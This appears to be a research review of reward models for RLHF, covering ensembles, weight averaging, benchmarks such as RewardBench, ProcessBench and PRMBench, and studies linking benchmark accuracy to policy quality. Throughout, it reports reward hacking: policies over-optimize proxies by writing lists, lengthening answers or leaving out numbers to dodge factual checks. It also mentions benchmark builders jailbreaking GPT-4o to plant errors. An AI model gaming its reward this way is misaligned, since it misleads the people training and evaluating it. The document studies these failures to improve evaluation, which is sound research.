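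The 25 reward models had similar accuracies on held-out data from the training distribution, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two of the largest models (3 billion parameters) were each used to choose the best of 64 Reddit summaries, they picked the same one 43% of the time if they shared pretraining and only 26% if they didn't.

An ensemble can exploit this disagreement. The team compared ensembles of five models with different pretraining ("pretrain ensembles") to ensembles of five models fine-tuned from one pretrained model ("finetune ensembles", the kind Coste's team used). With the mean rule and the 3-billion-parameter models, the best-of-64 summaries beat the starting policy's 90.0% of the time for the pretrain ensemble, 87.3% for the finetune ensemble and 85.3% for the average single model. A larger reward model judged these comparisons.

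The training results show the difference more clearly. For summarization with 770-million-parameter reward models, the team weakened the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01, which lets the policy optimize harder. The larger reward model's average score for the resulting policies changed as follows:

| Reward used in training | Penalty 0.03 | Penalty 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single model | 1.51 | 1.43 |
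| Finetune ensemble, mean | 1.66 | 1.56 |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean | 1.85 | 2.04 |

Only the pretrain ensemble could make use of the extra freedom. With the smallest reward models, even pretrain ensembles over-optimized.

The choice of rule mattered much less than the choice of members. The mean was usually at or near the top, and the team found the minimum worse overall. These results may be consistent with Coste's, because the cautious rules came out slightly ahead on summarization with the smaller reward models, where the members' scores were probably noisier. Coste's proxies were smaller still, and a quarter of their labels were wrong in the runs where the mean failed.

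Eisenstein's team then examined the trained policies' outputs. A policy trained for helpfulness with a pretrain ensemble wrote about half of its answers as lists, compared with only about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the original post. On a third task, which rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be false.

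None of the three rules helps here. If all five members overrate lists, the lowest score is also too high, and the variance is small because the members agree. The team explains that ensemble members tend to disagree about borderline cases but can all be confidently wrong about text far from their training data, which is the kind of text optimization leads the policy to produce.

This also suggests why Coste's results looked better. In Coste's experiments, the gold model supplied both the training labels and the final grade. If it overrated long answers, the proxies would learn to overrate them too, and the gold score would count the resulting long answers as a success. Eisenstein's larger reward model had a similar problem, because it was trained on the same preference data as the proxies. Evaluation with PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on that data, revealed more over-optimization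 after reinforcement learning. I find the evidence from human preference data more convincing, and it shows that ensembles don't solve the problem.

### Averaging weights and cheaper ensembles

An ensemble of five reward models costs five times as much to run, on every response the policy writes during training. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, averaged the models' weights instead of their scores, so that M fine-tuned reward models become a single one:

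φ = (φ₁ + … + φₘ) / M, with m = M

Each φᵢ is the full set of weights of one fine-tuned reward model. Averaging these weights works because the models start from the same pretrained weights and fine-tuning doesn't move them far apart. Averaging the weights of unrelated networks normally produces a useless model.

The team argues that weight averaging also filters out noise better than score averaging does. In their simplified model, if a share p of the runs learns to use some feature of the text, that feature's influence is proportional to p under score averaging and to p² under weight averaging. Suppose 90% of runs pick up a useful feature and 20% memorize a quirk of some mislabelled pairs. The useful feature then has 4.5 times the quirk's influence under score averaging (0.9 to 0.2) and about 20 times under weight averaging (0.81 to 0.04). Consistent with this, when the team flipped 25%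 of the training labels, the weight-averaged model memorized fewer of the wrong labels than the score-averaged ensemble did.

On summarization, a policy trained with WARM beat one trained with the best single reward model 79.4% of the time. The judge was the same language model that had labelled the training data, so the caution about shared errors applies here too. WARM also beat score averaging, including when both used two models. The experiments limited score averaging to two models because larger ensembles would have needed too many resources, while WARM averaged the weights of up to ten. Increasing that number from six to ten delayed over-optimization but did not improve the best policy. In one best-of-N test, the second most accurate single reward model gave better results than the most accurate one.

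Under the p² argument, a mistake that every run learns has p = 1 and keeps its full weight, a limit the team doesn't discuss at length. WARM's models must also share their pretraining, so the method can't use the kind of diversity that helped most in Eisenstein's experiments.

Other groups reduced the number of parameters trained for each ensemble member. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, froze one base model and trained five small sets of added weights (LoRA adapters), with an extra loss term to keep the adapters different from one another. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, this meant training 1.25% of the parameters. On the summarization task, a policy trained on the mean of the five scores still over-optimized badly, but subtracting their standard deviation from the mean stopped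 this. The ensemble was only slightly more accurate on that task than a single fully fine-tuned reward model (69.7% against 69.4%), but the policy trained with the ensemble and the penalty had a much higher gold score than the policy trained with the single model.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) went further and shared everything except the final scoring layer. One reward model with three such layers led to gold scores similar to those from three separate models. But it isn't settled how much the members of an ensemble should share. *UMM-RM* (2025), in its review of earlier work, cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles resisted over-optimization better than ensembles that differed only in the final layer.

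None of these lower-compute methods keeps the separate pretraining that made Eisenstein's ensembles more robust, and even separate pretraining did not remove every error. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) still describes the field this way, saying that ensemble members with different pretraining do better under optimization but all share some failures.

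## Benchmarks that made accuracy the common measure, 2024 to early 2025

Gao's and Coste's teams judged reward models by optimizing against them, which is far too slow for a developer choosing among dozens of public ones. A quicker method was to check how often a reward model agreed with held-out labels from an older preference dataset. But people disagree about so many of those pairs that accuracy reaches at most 60 to 70%, and newer datasets often came without a test set. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) gave these reasons in *RewardBench* for building a benchmark specifically for reward models, which they released that March. By January 2025, other groups had added RM-Bench and RMB for whole responses, and ProcessBench and PRMBench for reasoning steps.

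### RewardBench

Each item in RewardBench is a triple of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. Where possible, the label rests on something checkable, such as a bug or a wrong fact. The measure is pairwise accuracy, so guessing scores 50%. The four main categories contain 2,985 triples:

- Chat (358 triples) has ordinary requests, mostly with one answer from a strong model and one from a much weaker model.
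- Chat Hard (456) has close calls and trick questions. In many of them the rejected response is well written but answers a slightly different prompt.
- Safety (740) mixes harmful requests, where the reward model should prefer a refusal, with harmless requests that contain alarming words, where it should prefer an answer.
- Reasoning (1,431) sets working code against buggy code, and human solutions to maths problems against wrong ones from a language model.

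A fifth category, Prior Sets, takes about 17,200 pairs from older preference datasets and counts half as much as the others. In a later 2024 revision of the paper the leader was ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, with 96.9 on Chat, 76.8 on Chat Hard, 92.2 on Safety, 97.3 on Reasoning and 74.3 on Prior Sets:

(96.9 + 76.8 + 92.2 + 97.3 + 0.5 · 74.3) / 4.5 = 89.0

A reward model's overall score on *RewardBench* can hide serious weaknesses. Starling-RM-34B topped the leaderboard at launch, according to the Allen Institute for AI's announcement of the benchmark. But on the Chat Hard items whose rejected response answers a similar but different prompt, it was right only 31.3% of the time, well below chance. The safety results distinguish reward models that prefer refusals too often from those that prefer them too rarely. UltraRM-13b preferred the refusal for only 18% of dangerous requests, but it preferred an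 answer for 94.8% of harmless requests that contained alarming words. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat preferred the refusal for 93% of the dangerous requests, but it preferred an answer for only 41.6% of the harmless ones.

### Style, subtle errors and longer lists

If a strong model writes the chosen response and a weak one the rejected response, a reward model can pick the chosen one by recognizing the strong model's style. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with three descriptions of Schrödinger's cat. A public reward model scored the correct one 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the description wrong but only lowered the score to 4.47. A longer version with the same mistake scored 4.66.

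The team therefore had GPT-4o write both responses for most of their 1,327 prompts. In the chat category, they used a jailbreak to make it insert factual errors, which people verified. For code and maths, they sampled repeatedly until they had one response that passed an automatic check and one that failed. They produced each response in three styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting. Comparing every chosen version with every rejected version gives nine comparisons per prompt. Three are "easy" (the chosen response has the more elaborate style), three are "normal" (the styles match) and three are "hard" (the rejected response has the more elaborate style).

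Guessing scores 50% on easy, normal and hard comparisons. A reward model that looks only at style would also average about 50%, with 100% on easy comparisons, about 50% on normal ones and 0% on hard ones. The best reward model in the paper, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 70.1%, with 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones. It scored only 28.4% on hard maths comparisons. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct did better on hard comparisons (69.4%) than on easy ones (57.5%), so it seems to have the opposite bias and favour short answers.

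*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) focuses more on coverage. It sorts about 3,200 prompts, mainly from real conversations, into 37 scenarios that test helpfulness and 12 that test harmlessness. Fourteen language models wrote the responses. GPT-4 listed the features a good answer to each prompt should have, then graded every response on a five-point scale. The team used these grades to build more than 18,000 pairs.

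They also built lists with one winner and at least two losers. For a list to count, the reward model must rank the winner above every loser:

best-of-N accuracy = (1/M) · Σᵢ Πⱼ g(winnerᵢ, loserᵢⱼ)

M is the number of lists, and g is 1 if the reward model prefers the winner to that loser and 0 otherwise. A single mistake makes the product 0. With two losers, a reward model that assigns random scores succeeds 1 time in 3, while a generative model that guesses each comparison separately succeeds 1 time in 4. With four losers, the figures are 1 in 5 and 1 in 16. This may partly explain why generative models lost more accuracy than discriminative ones when the team moved from pairs to lists.

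GPT-4o had the best overall score, 73.8%, and Starling-RM-34B was the best discriminative model, with 71.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led on helpfulness, choosing the response GPT-4 had labeled better in 83.8% of pairs. People who compared a sample of these pairs agreed with GPT-4's labels less often, 75.4% of the time, so a helpfulness score above about 75% may only reflect closer agreement with GPT-4's preferences.

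### Finding the wrong step

ProcessBench (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), from Alibaba's Qwen team, consists of 3,400 solutions to maths problems, ranging from GSM8K to olympiad level. For each solution, a PRM has to identify the first wrong step or conclude that there is none. In one example, the task is to find n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208° but then applies a false rule, cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and the PRM should identify that step. The team recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematics and kept a solution only if three of them agreed on the label, discarding about 30%.

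The score combines two accuracies. Let a be the share of flawed solutions in which the PRM finds the first wrong step, and b the share of sound solutions that it accepts in full. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b). On the GSM8K problems, the Math-Shepherd PRM had a = 32.4% and b = 91.7%:

F1 = 2 · 32.4 · 91.7 / (32.4 + 91.7) = 47.9

The ordinary average would be 62, which overstates the performance of a PRM that misses two thirds of the errors. A PRM that approved everything would have an ordinary average of 50 but an F1 of 0. A seven-step solution has eight possible answers, so a random guess is right about 12% of the time, not 50%.

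These are some of the F1 scores from the paper, where Omni-MATH is the hardest set of problems and the average covers all four sets:

| Model | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Math-Shepherd PRM | 47.9 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| The team's own PRM, trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o, prompted to find the error | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
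| o1-mini, prompted to find the error | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

Zheng's team attributes the weakness of PRMs like Math-Shepherd partly to labels based on sampled completions. Among solutions with a correct final answer, annotators found a wrong step in 3.5% on GSM8K but 51.8% on Omni-MATH. On hard problems, a correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the steps were correct.

Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBench*, wanted to know which kinds of error PRMs miss. They took correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o rewrite them to contain a specific flaw. The resulting benchmark has 6,216 items and 83,456 step labels in nine categories, which fall under three headings:

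- Simplicity covers redundant steps and circular reasoning.
- Soundness covers false statements, contradictions between steps, rules borrowed from a setting where they don't apply, and confidently stated errors.
- Sensitivity covers missing conditions and subtly altered statements, and also whether a PRM accepts several different correct solutions to one problem.

The main measure, PRMScore, is a weighted sum of two F1 scores, one for recognizing correct steps and one for recognizing wrong ones. Random guessing scored 50.0 and people scored 83.8. The best models, o1-mini and an early Gemini reasoning model, scored 68.8, and the best dedicated PRM scored 68.2. Many PRMs approve almost every step. ReasonEval-7B, for example, accepted 95.5% of correct steps but caught only 21.2% of wrong ones. Redundancy was especially hard to detect, which is unsurprising for PRMs trained to look for errors,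 since a redundant step can be true.

### The case for accuracy

The strongest practical argument for these benchmarks is that they take little work to run. Testing a discriminative reward model on the four main categories of RewardBench means scoring 5,970 existing responses, without generating text or training a policy. Malik and colleagues argue that a good benchmark should predict how a reward model will perform in use and so save developers from running the full experiment. Zhou and colleagues point out that benchmark labels can also be reused indefinitely, whereas judging the outputs that a reward model selects, or those of a policy trained with it, requires new human or AI feedback each time the reward model or the policy changes.

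Accuracy also measures the reward model separately from the policy. Many other things affect a trained policy, so the reward model may not be the cause of a bad result. Zheng and colleagues make a similar complaint about best-of-N tests of PRMs, whose results depend heavily on the model that generates the solutions. With a fixed set of responses, every reward model is tested on the same comparisons, and anyone can repeat the test.

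A benchmark can also show where a reward model fails. Category scores on RewardBench and RM-Bench can show a developer that the reward model favours refusals or long answers, which wouldn't be clear from a poor policy. Lambert says in VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production* that users can look at the dimensions that matter to them instead of one overall score.

### What the benchmarks' authors measured

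The RewardBench paper at first gave no evidence that higher scores lead to better policies. Lambert and colleagues called relating the scores to usefulness in RLHF a "crucial next step" and said experiments with best-of-N and PPO were under way. The ProcessBench paper doesn't test downstream use either, but it presents error detection as valuable in its own right, as a way for people to supervise AI systems on problems that are hard to check.

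Of the five original papers, only *RM-Bench* compares scores with trained policies. Liu, Yao and colleagues took four reward models, each trained on a different preference dataset, and the four policies another group had trained with them using PPO. Across maths, code and safety tasks, RM-Bench accuracy had a correlation of 0.55 with policy performance (p = 0.07), against 0.21 for RewardBench (p = 0.51). The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong arising by chance if the two measures were unrelated. The abstract calls the correlation strong, which overstates it. Both p-values are consistent with 12 data points, presumably four reward models in three task areas, and four reward models are very few. The team also used hard accuracy for maths and safety but normal accuracy for code, because code tends to come in one style. With so few reward models, this choice could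 change the result.

Zhou's team used best-of-N instead, because they considered reinforcement learning too slow and unstable. Each discriminative reward model picked one of five responses, and the team graded the picks on three outside benchmarks. RMB rankings correlated positively with the results, generally more strongly for its lists than for its pairs, while RewardBench rankings correlated poorly. This supports using lists to predict how well a reward model selects responses, which is much like the task the lists test, but it isn't evidence about training.

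Song's team found almost no relationship. They had seven PRMs each choose among eight solutions per problem, and compared the share of correct choices, averaged over two sets of maths problems, with PRMScore:

| PRM | PRMScore | Correct choices from eight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 47.0 | 74.3% |
| Llemma-PRM-7B | 52.0 | 72.8% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-8B | 54.2 | 73.0% |
| MATHMinos-7B | 54.2 | 73.7% |
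| ReasonEval-7B | 60.1 | 72.7% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 65.1 | 75.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 65.5 | 73.4% |

Somers' D, which measures how well two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.05. Song and colleagues conclude that PRMs can pick right answers while missing bad steps, which a policy could learn to exploit in training. This is plausible and fits the value labels behind Math-Shepherd. But the selection results span only 2.4 points, so their order may be mostly noise. The experiment also doesn't show that a PRM with a higher PRMScore would train a better policy.

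### Saturation and reused data

The scores above are mostly from 2024 and early 2025, and RewardBench scores soon stopped separating the best reward models. One model already had 99.4% on Chat in the 2024 revision. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) list INF-ORM-70B at 95.0 overall and describe the benchmark as nearly saturated at the top. They don't weight the section scores, which gives ArmoRM 90.5 instead of 89.0, so the like-for-like gain since 2024 is about 4.5 points. The leaderboard is still online in Ai2's *Reward Bench* collection on Hugging Face.

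INF-ORM-70B scored 95 on RewardBench but only 76.5 on RewardBench 2, so a score of 95 doesn't mean that reward modelling is nearly solved. Part of the drop comes from having to pick one response out of four. A model that judges 95% of independent pairs correctly would pick the right one about 86% of the time. The rest presumably comes from harder material. Malik and colleagues also found that scores on the two versions agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for their own. They see this as a possible sign of "metric capture", meaning that developers had tuned their reward models to the first version.

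The other benchmarks remain in use. *AdaJudge*, a reward modelling paper from January 2026, reports results on RM-Bench. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) used ProcessBench, and the strongest model in its comparison was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, from January 2025.

Overlap between RewardBench and other data is another reason for caution. Many of its prompts come from AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and other tests that developers also use to evaluate policies. Malik's team warns that a correlation between a benchmark and such tests may partly reflect the shared prompts. Lambert's team noticed that UltraRM-13b and PairRM, which did well on Prior Sets, had been trained on other parts of the same datasets.

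For PRMs the main concern is PRM800K, because some of its training problems come from the MATH test set. ProcessBench draws on the same test set, so Zheng's team removed the shared problems before training their own PRM, and anyone else who trains on PRM800K would have to do the same. PRMBench reuses correct solutions from both the training and test parts of PRM800K, so a PRM trained on that data may already have seen the original of a solution it has to check for planted errors. That exposure doesn't guarantee a high score, since Llemma-PRM800k-7B, named after the dataset, scored 52.0 on PRMBench, barely above chance.

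### Bias in high-ranking reward models

None of these benchmarks tests directly for social stereotypes. Ghazaryan and Dönmez, whose study first appeared in May 2026, tested 27 models and examined five with high RewardBench scores (83.2 to 95.0) in detail. In one test, the reward model scored two continuations of a sentence, one that fitted a stereotype and one that contradicted it. Skywork-8B preferred the stereotype in about 51% of pairs overall because opposite biases nearly cancelled. Its reported log-odds work out to about 64% for gender, 58% for professions, 43% for race and 40% for religion. Among the 16 dedicated reward models in the study, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes and none significantly preferred continuations that contradicted them.

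One bias test can also miss a bias that another detects. ArmoRM showed almost no preference when only the pronoun in a sentence changed from female to male, but it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five models.

RewardBench scores predicted some of these results. Across 24 models, they had a rank correlation of 0.80 with average accuracy on safety, moral norms and ethics, 0.56 with avoiding racial stereotypes and 0.52 with avoiding religious ones. For gender the correlation was −0.37 and not statistically significant. Even the 0.80 correlation depends on including policies trained directly on preferences, whose implicit rewards the study also scored. Among 13 dedicated reward models, that correlation fell to 0.48 and was no longer significant.

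Some apparent failures came from how the test presented its questions. INF-ORM-70B, the model with the highest RewardBench score, ranked the morally acceptable action first in only 39.4% of properly matched everyday cases, but in 99.6% when the prompt specified the kind of response required. The stereotype results were less sensitive to wording, since any gender, profession or race preferences kept the same direction under clearer instructions. Ghazaryan and Dönmez did not train policies with these reward models, so it is unknown how much of the bias a policy would pick up.

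## Accuracy tested against policies, October 2024 to 2026

Lambert's team released RewardBench in March 2024 without testing whether a higher score leads to a better policy. That October, three other groups published experiments on the question. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) optimized a policy against ten reward models and graded the results with the same ten, treating each in turn as the ground truth. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reported that moderately accurate reward models trained better policies than the most accurate ones. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained nine policies and had people vote on their answers. Malik and colleagues tested both selection and training in June 2025, and Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) did the same for individual users' preferences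 in *Personalized RewardBench*.

The table lists the main experiments. A Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, and a Spearman correlation measures how well their rankings agree. Both run from −1 to 1.

| Study | Reward models | Policy | Optimizer | Outside measure of quality | Correlation with accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Best-of-16 | Seven test sets | 0.87 (Pearson) |
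| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Best-of-1280 | Another of the ten reward models | 0.75 (Spearman) |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | Best-of-16 | Language model with each user's criteria | 0.26 (Spearman) |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | PPO | Another of the ten reward models | 0.61 (Spearman) |
| Chen and colleagues | Checkpoints for three tasks | T5 small, base and large | PPO | Three other reward models | No coefficient; middling accuracy did best |
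| Frick and colleagues | 9 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | DPO | 12,190 human votes | 0.77 (Pearson) |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | PPO | Nine test sets | Low |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | PPO | Language model with each user's criteria | 0.37 (Spearman) |

These coefficients aren't directly comparable. A set of reward models that ranges from terrible to excellent will usually show a higher correlation than a set of nine good ones, even if accuracy matters just as much in both. All the studies score complete responses, so they don't cover process reward models.

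### Choosing among responses

The strongest evidence that accuracy predicts a reward model's usefulness comes from using reward models to select responses. Malik's team sampled 16 responses to each prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open policy trained by imitation, and had each of 113 reward models pick one. The prompts came from seven existing tests covering maths, coding, factual questions, instruction following, general reasoning and chat. Scores on the benchmark's maths questions predicted results in maths and coding especially well. Scores on its factuality questions correlated most strongly with the overall result, which makes sense because spotting invented facts should help with almost any task.

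Wen and colleagues used a more artificial set-up. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data but flipped a different share of the labels for each. One model served as the gold model and the other nine as proxies, and then the roles rotated, which gave 90 gold-proxy pairs. A proxy's accuracy was how often it agreed with the gold model about RewardBench's responses. To measure policy quality, they optimized one policy against the proxy and another against the gold model, with identical settings, and calculated

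ratio = (J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π*) − J(π₀))

Here J is a policy's average gold score, π is the policy optimized against the proxy, π* is the policy optimized against the gold model, and π₀ is the starting policy. If J is 2.5 for π, 3 for π* and 1 for π₀, the ratio is 0.75, so optimizing against the proxy produced three quarters of the improvement that optimizing against the gold model did. A negative ratio means that optimizing against the proxy made the policy worse.

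For best-of-1280, the Spearman correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75. Wen's team describe the overall relationship as weak. That seems too low a description for a coefficient of this size, but accuracy did leave a lot unexplained, and proxies with similar accuracy often had quite different ratios. Choosing the most accurate of the nine proxies wouldn't always have given the best result. The team measured this with the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the most accurate proxy always gives the best result and 0.5 if it always gives the second best. It was 0.63, while picking a proxy at random would give about 0.31.

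The 90 pairs also provide less evidence than 90 independent pairs would, because they come from only ten reward models that differ mainly in how noisy their labels were. Most of the gold models had themselves learned from partly flipped labels. Wen's team therefore also varied how much of the training data the reward models had seen and, separately, which language model they started from. The correlation was clearly lower when the amount of data varied than when the starting model did. In a more realistic test, public reward models each chose among 32 responses, and GPT-4o graded the choices. Higher RewardBench accuracy again tended to go with better results, though with a lot of scatter.

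If a proxy's errors were simple random noise, accuracy would be enough to predict how much of its improvement is real. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Wen's team write the relationship as a pair of equations that they solve numerically, but it reduces to a short formula:

real share of the gain = sin²(π · (a − 0.5))

In this formula a is the pairwise accuracy as a fraction, and π is the constant 3.14. At 60% accuracy, only about 10% of a rise in the proxy's score is a rise in the gold score. At 75% accuracy it is half, and at 90% it is about 90%. But some measured results were far from this curve. With one gold model, the gold score hardly fell as N grew, but with another it fell for nearly every proxy, including proxies about as accurate as those in the first case. As Gao's team had pointed out about over-optimization,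 random noise can't make the gold score fall, so some of these proxies must have had systematic errors that didn't show in their accuracy.

Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, because it ranks the best available response first.

The results of Ma and colleagues are much weaker. Their benchmark has 2,830 pairs of answers to questions from real users. Both answers are meant to be good in general, but only the chosen one meets that user's criteria. No model tested scored above 76% accuracy in any of the three subject areas. The low accuracy isn't surprising, because by default the reward models were given no information about the user. Human raters also gave the rejected answers somewhat lower marks for general helpfulness, so some of the accuracy may come from differences in general quality.

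Ma's team tested whether accuracy on their benchmark predicts how well reward models select responses. Six reward models each chose among 16 responses from a very small policy, and a larger language model graded the choices using the user's criteria. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and these grades was 0.26, compared with 0.09 for two older benchmarks of personal preferences. With six reward models, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the result doesn't support the team's claim that their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy. They defend the rankings on the grounds that each accuracy is based on roughly 770 to 1,070 pairs per subject area. That makes each reward model's accuracy precise, but the correlation is still based on only six reward models.

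NDCG, a ranking measure that gives more weight to the top places, looks far better at 0.92. But the older benchmarks scored 0.66 and 0.70 with almost no rank correlation, so a high NDCG is easy to get.

### Which test pairs predict best

Changing a benchmark's test pairs can change how well accuracy predicts results. Wen's team kept their reward models and policies fixed and varied the test set.

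Testing reward models on responses from the policy that a developer plans to optimize helped less than expected. When Llama-3-8B's own responses replaced RewardBench's, the Spearman correlation between accuracy and PPO results rose slightly, from 0.61 to 0.65, but the correlation with best-of-N results fell from 0.75 to 0.64. Accuracy on responses from Vicuna-7B, an older model, predicted best-of-N results better than accuracy on the policy's own responses did.

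The quality of the responses mattered more than their origin. The pairs that best predicted best-of-N results set a middling response against a poor one, while those that best predicted PPO results set a very good response against a middling one. Wen's team suggest that PPO optimizes harder, so the policy soon writes mostly responses that the gold model ranks highly, and the reward model has to tell those apart. A benchmark that pairs a strong model's answer with a much weaker model's, as much of RewardBench's Chat category does, is therefore poorly suited to predicting PPO results.

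Testing accuracy on the same subject as the policy helped only with best-of-N selection. Accuracy on maths prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-N results on maths prompts, but only 0.15 with PPO results on maths prompts. Accuracy on safety prompts correlated more strongly with PPO's maths results (0.31). PPO trains on all the prompts together, so what the policy learns from one kind of prompt can change its answers to another. This is a problem for developers who choose a reward model for PPO by its score in the category they care about.

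The team suggests collecting more responses per prompt. Going from two to five raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. These gains are small and come partly from having more data. When the team held the total number of responses constant, collecting more responses to fewer prompts was still generally better. When they held the number of human comparisons constant, the advantage remained for best-of-N but mostly disappeared for PPO.

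Calibration, meaning how well the gap between two scores matches the actual probability that one response is better, barely correlated with the results (0.17 for best-of-N and 0.06 for PPO).

### Training with PPO

Wen's team found a lower correlation with PPO than with best-of-N (0.61 against 0.75), and the mean reciprocal rank fell to 0.52. They ran PPO without a KL penalty, which few developers would do. In a follow-up with the same reward models, the Spearman correlation rose from 0.48 without a penalty to 0.67 with a penalty weight of 0.05, then fell to 0.63 at 0.10. The rise is plausible because a policy that stays close to its starting point has less opportunity to exploit a reward model's errors. But the correlation without a penalty was 0.61 in the main experiment and 0.48 in the follow-up, so a difference of about 0.1 between settings may not mean much. The mean reciprocal rank,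 in contrast, fell from 0.52 to 0.38.

Malik and colleagues had the more realistic set-up, with 17 reward models and policy scores averaged over nine standard tests. The starting policy scored 54.1. A comparison policy trained on the same preference data with DPO (direct preference optimization, which trains directly on preference pairs) scored 60.3. Among reward models with low benchmark scores, higher scores roughly predicted better policies. But policies trained with reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark all performed about as well as the DPO policy.

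The team's reporting may have slightly reduced the differences between reward models. For each one, they tried a variety of settings and reported the best checkpoint, so over-optimization late in training would not have lowered a reward model's result.

The larger effect came from building the reward model from a different starting point than the policy. Some reward models built this way trained clearly worse policies despite high benchmark scores. In the main example, the policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT and the reward model came from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Both descend from the same Llama 3.1 base model and differ only in their later training, but that difference caused a significant drop. A weaker KL penalty didn't close the gap. Results also fell when the reward model was trained on a different set of prompts than PPO used.

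The highest-scoring reward model on a leaderboard may not be the best one for a given policy. When Malik's team compared 8-billion-parameter reward models trained on the same data, the one based on Llama Instruct scored 72.8 and the one based on Tulu SFT scored 68.2, but the second is the better match for this policy. The team advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to their own starting model, instead of downloading the reward model itself. They consider a good accuracy score necessary but not sufficient for training.

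RewardBench 2, RewardBench, RM-Bench and the two parts of Frick's benchmark all predicted selection well and PPO results badly. They also ranked the 17 reward models in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.97 between scores on RewardBench 2 and scores on the others.

Chen and colleagues make the boldest claim, that a more accurate reward model can produce a worse policy. They trained reward models for three qualities of long answers to factual questions (relevance, factual accuracy and completeness) and saved versions at different points in training. The early versions were little better than guessing, and the most accurate reached 69% for relevance, 77% for factual accuracy and 70% for completeness. They then used the saved versions to train three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, with PPO. In every case, the best policy came from a reward model of moderate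 accuracy.

This result may be unreliable because the judges of policy quality were three other reward models, with accuracies of 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%, about the same as those of the best reward models in the experiment. Judges that are wrong on about 22% to 30% of their test cases may not give the best policy the highest rating. Chen's team report no correlation coefficient and list only one random seed in their settings. They also acknowledge that they used one dataset, small policies and one reward-model architecture.

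They suggest that the most accurate reward models had overfitted. They also observed that the reward models most useful for relevance and completeness gave more variable rewards, while those most useful for factual accuracy gave less variable ones. Accuracy and reward variability are hard to separate in this experiment because both change as a reward model trains.

Ma's team found a slightly higher correlation for PPO (0.37) than for best-of-N (0.26), while Wen's and Malik's teams found the reverse. Six reward models are too few to make either coefficient, or the difference between them, reliable.

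### Human votes on trained policies

Of the five groups, only Frick and colleagues had people judge the trained policies. To find which low-compute measurement of a reward model best predicts the outcome of a full training run, they did full runs with nine reward models and compared the outcomes with many candidate measurements.

The nine runs differed only in the reward model. Each started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used the same 8,000 prompts, with 16 responses to each from the starting policy. The reward model scored the responses, and the highest-scoring one became the chosen response. The rejected response came from a randomly drawn place in the ranking, with the same draw for every reward model. The team then trained the policy on the 8,000 pairs with DPO.

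Over six days in September 2024, the nine policies and three unmodified Llama models were compared on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The comparisons drew 12,190 votes. The policy trained with Athene-RM-70B scored highest, at 1216, and the one trained with Nemotron-4-340B-Reward scored lowest, at 1172. The starting policy scored 1178, and four of the nine reward models produced a policy that people liked no better. From the scores, the best policy would be expected to win about 56% of direct comparisons with the worst.

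Larger reward models did not always train better policies. The Nemotron model was by far the largest, and the 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model trained a clearly better policy than the 20-billion-parameter one (1204 against 1173).

Simple pairwise accuracy on human votes was the best predictor of the final scores. Frick's team measured it on 16,038 earlier votes from Chatbot Arena and found a Pearson correlation of 0.77 with those scores. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they used each reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories instead of its average. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area where its reward model is weak, so the worst category matters more than the average.

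They also used each reward model to rank the 20 language models whose answers appear in the human votes, and compared its ranking with the one from the votes. How closely the two rankings agreed had almost no correlation with the outcome of training. A reward model can apparently rank language models correctly by average quality while scoring individual answers wrongly, and training depends on the individual scores.

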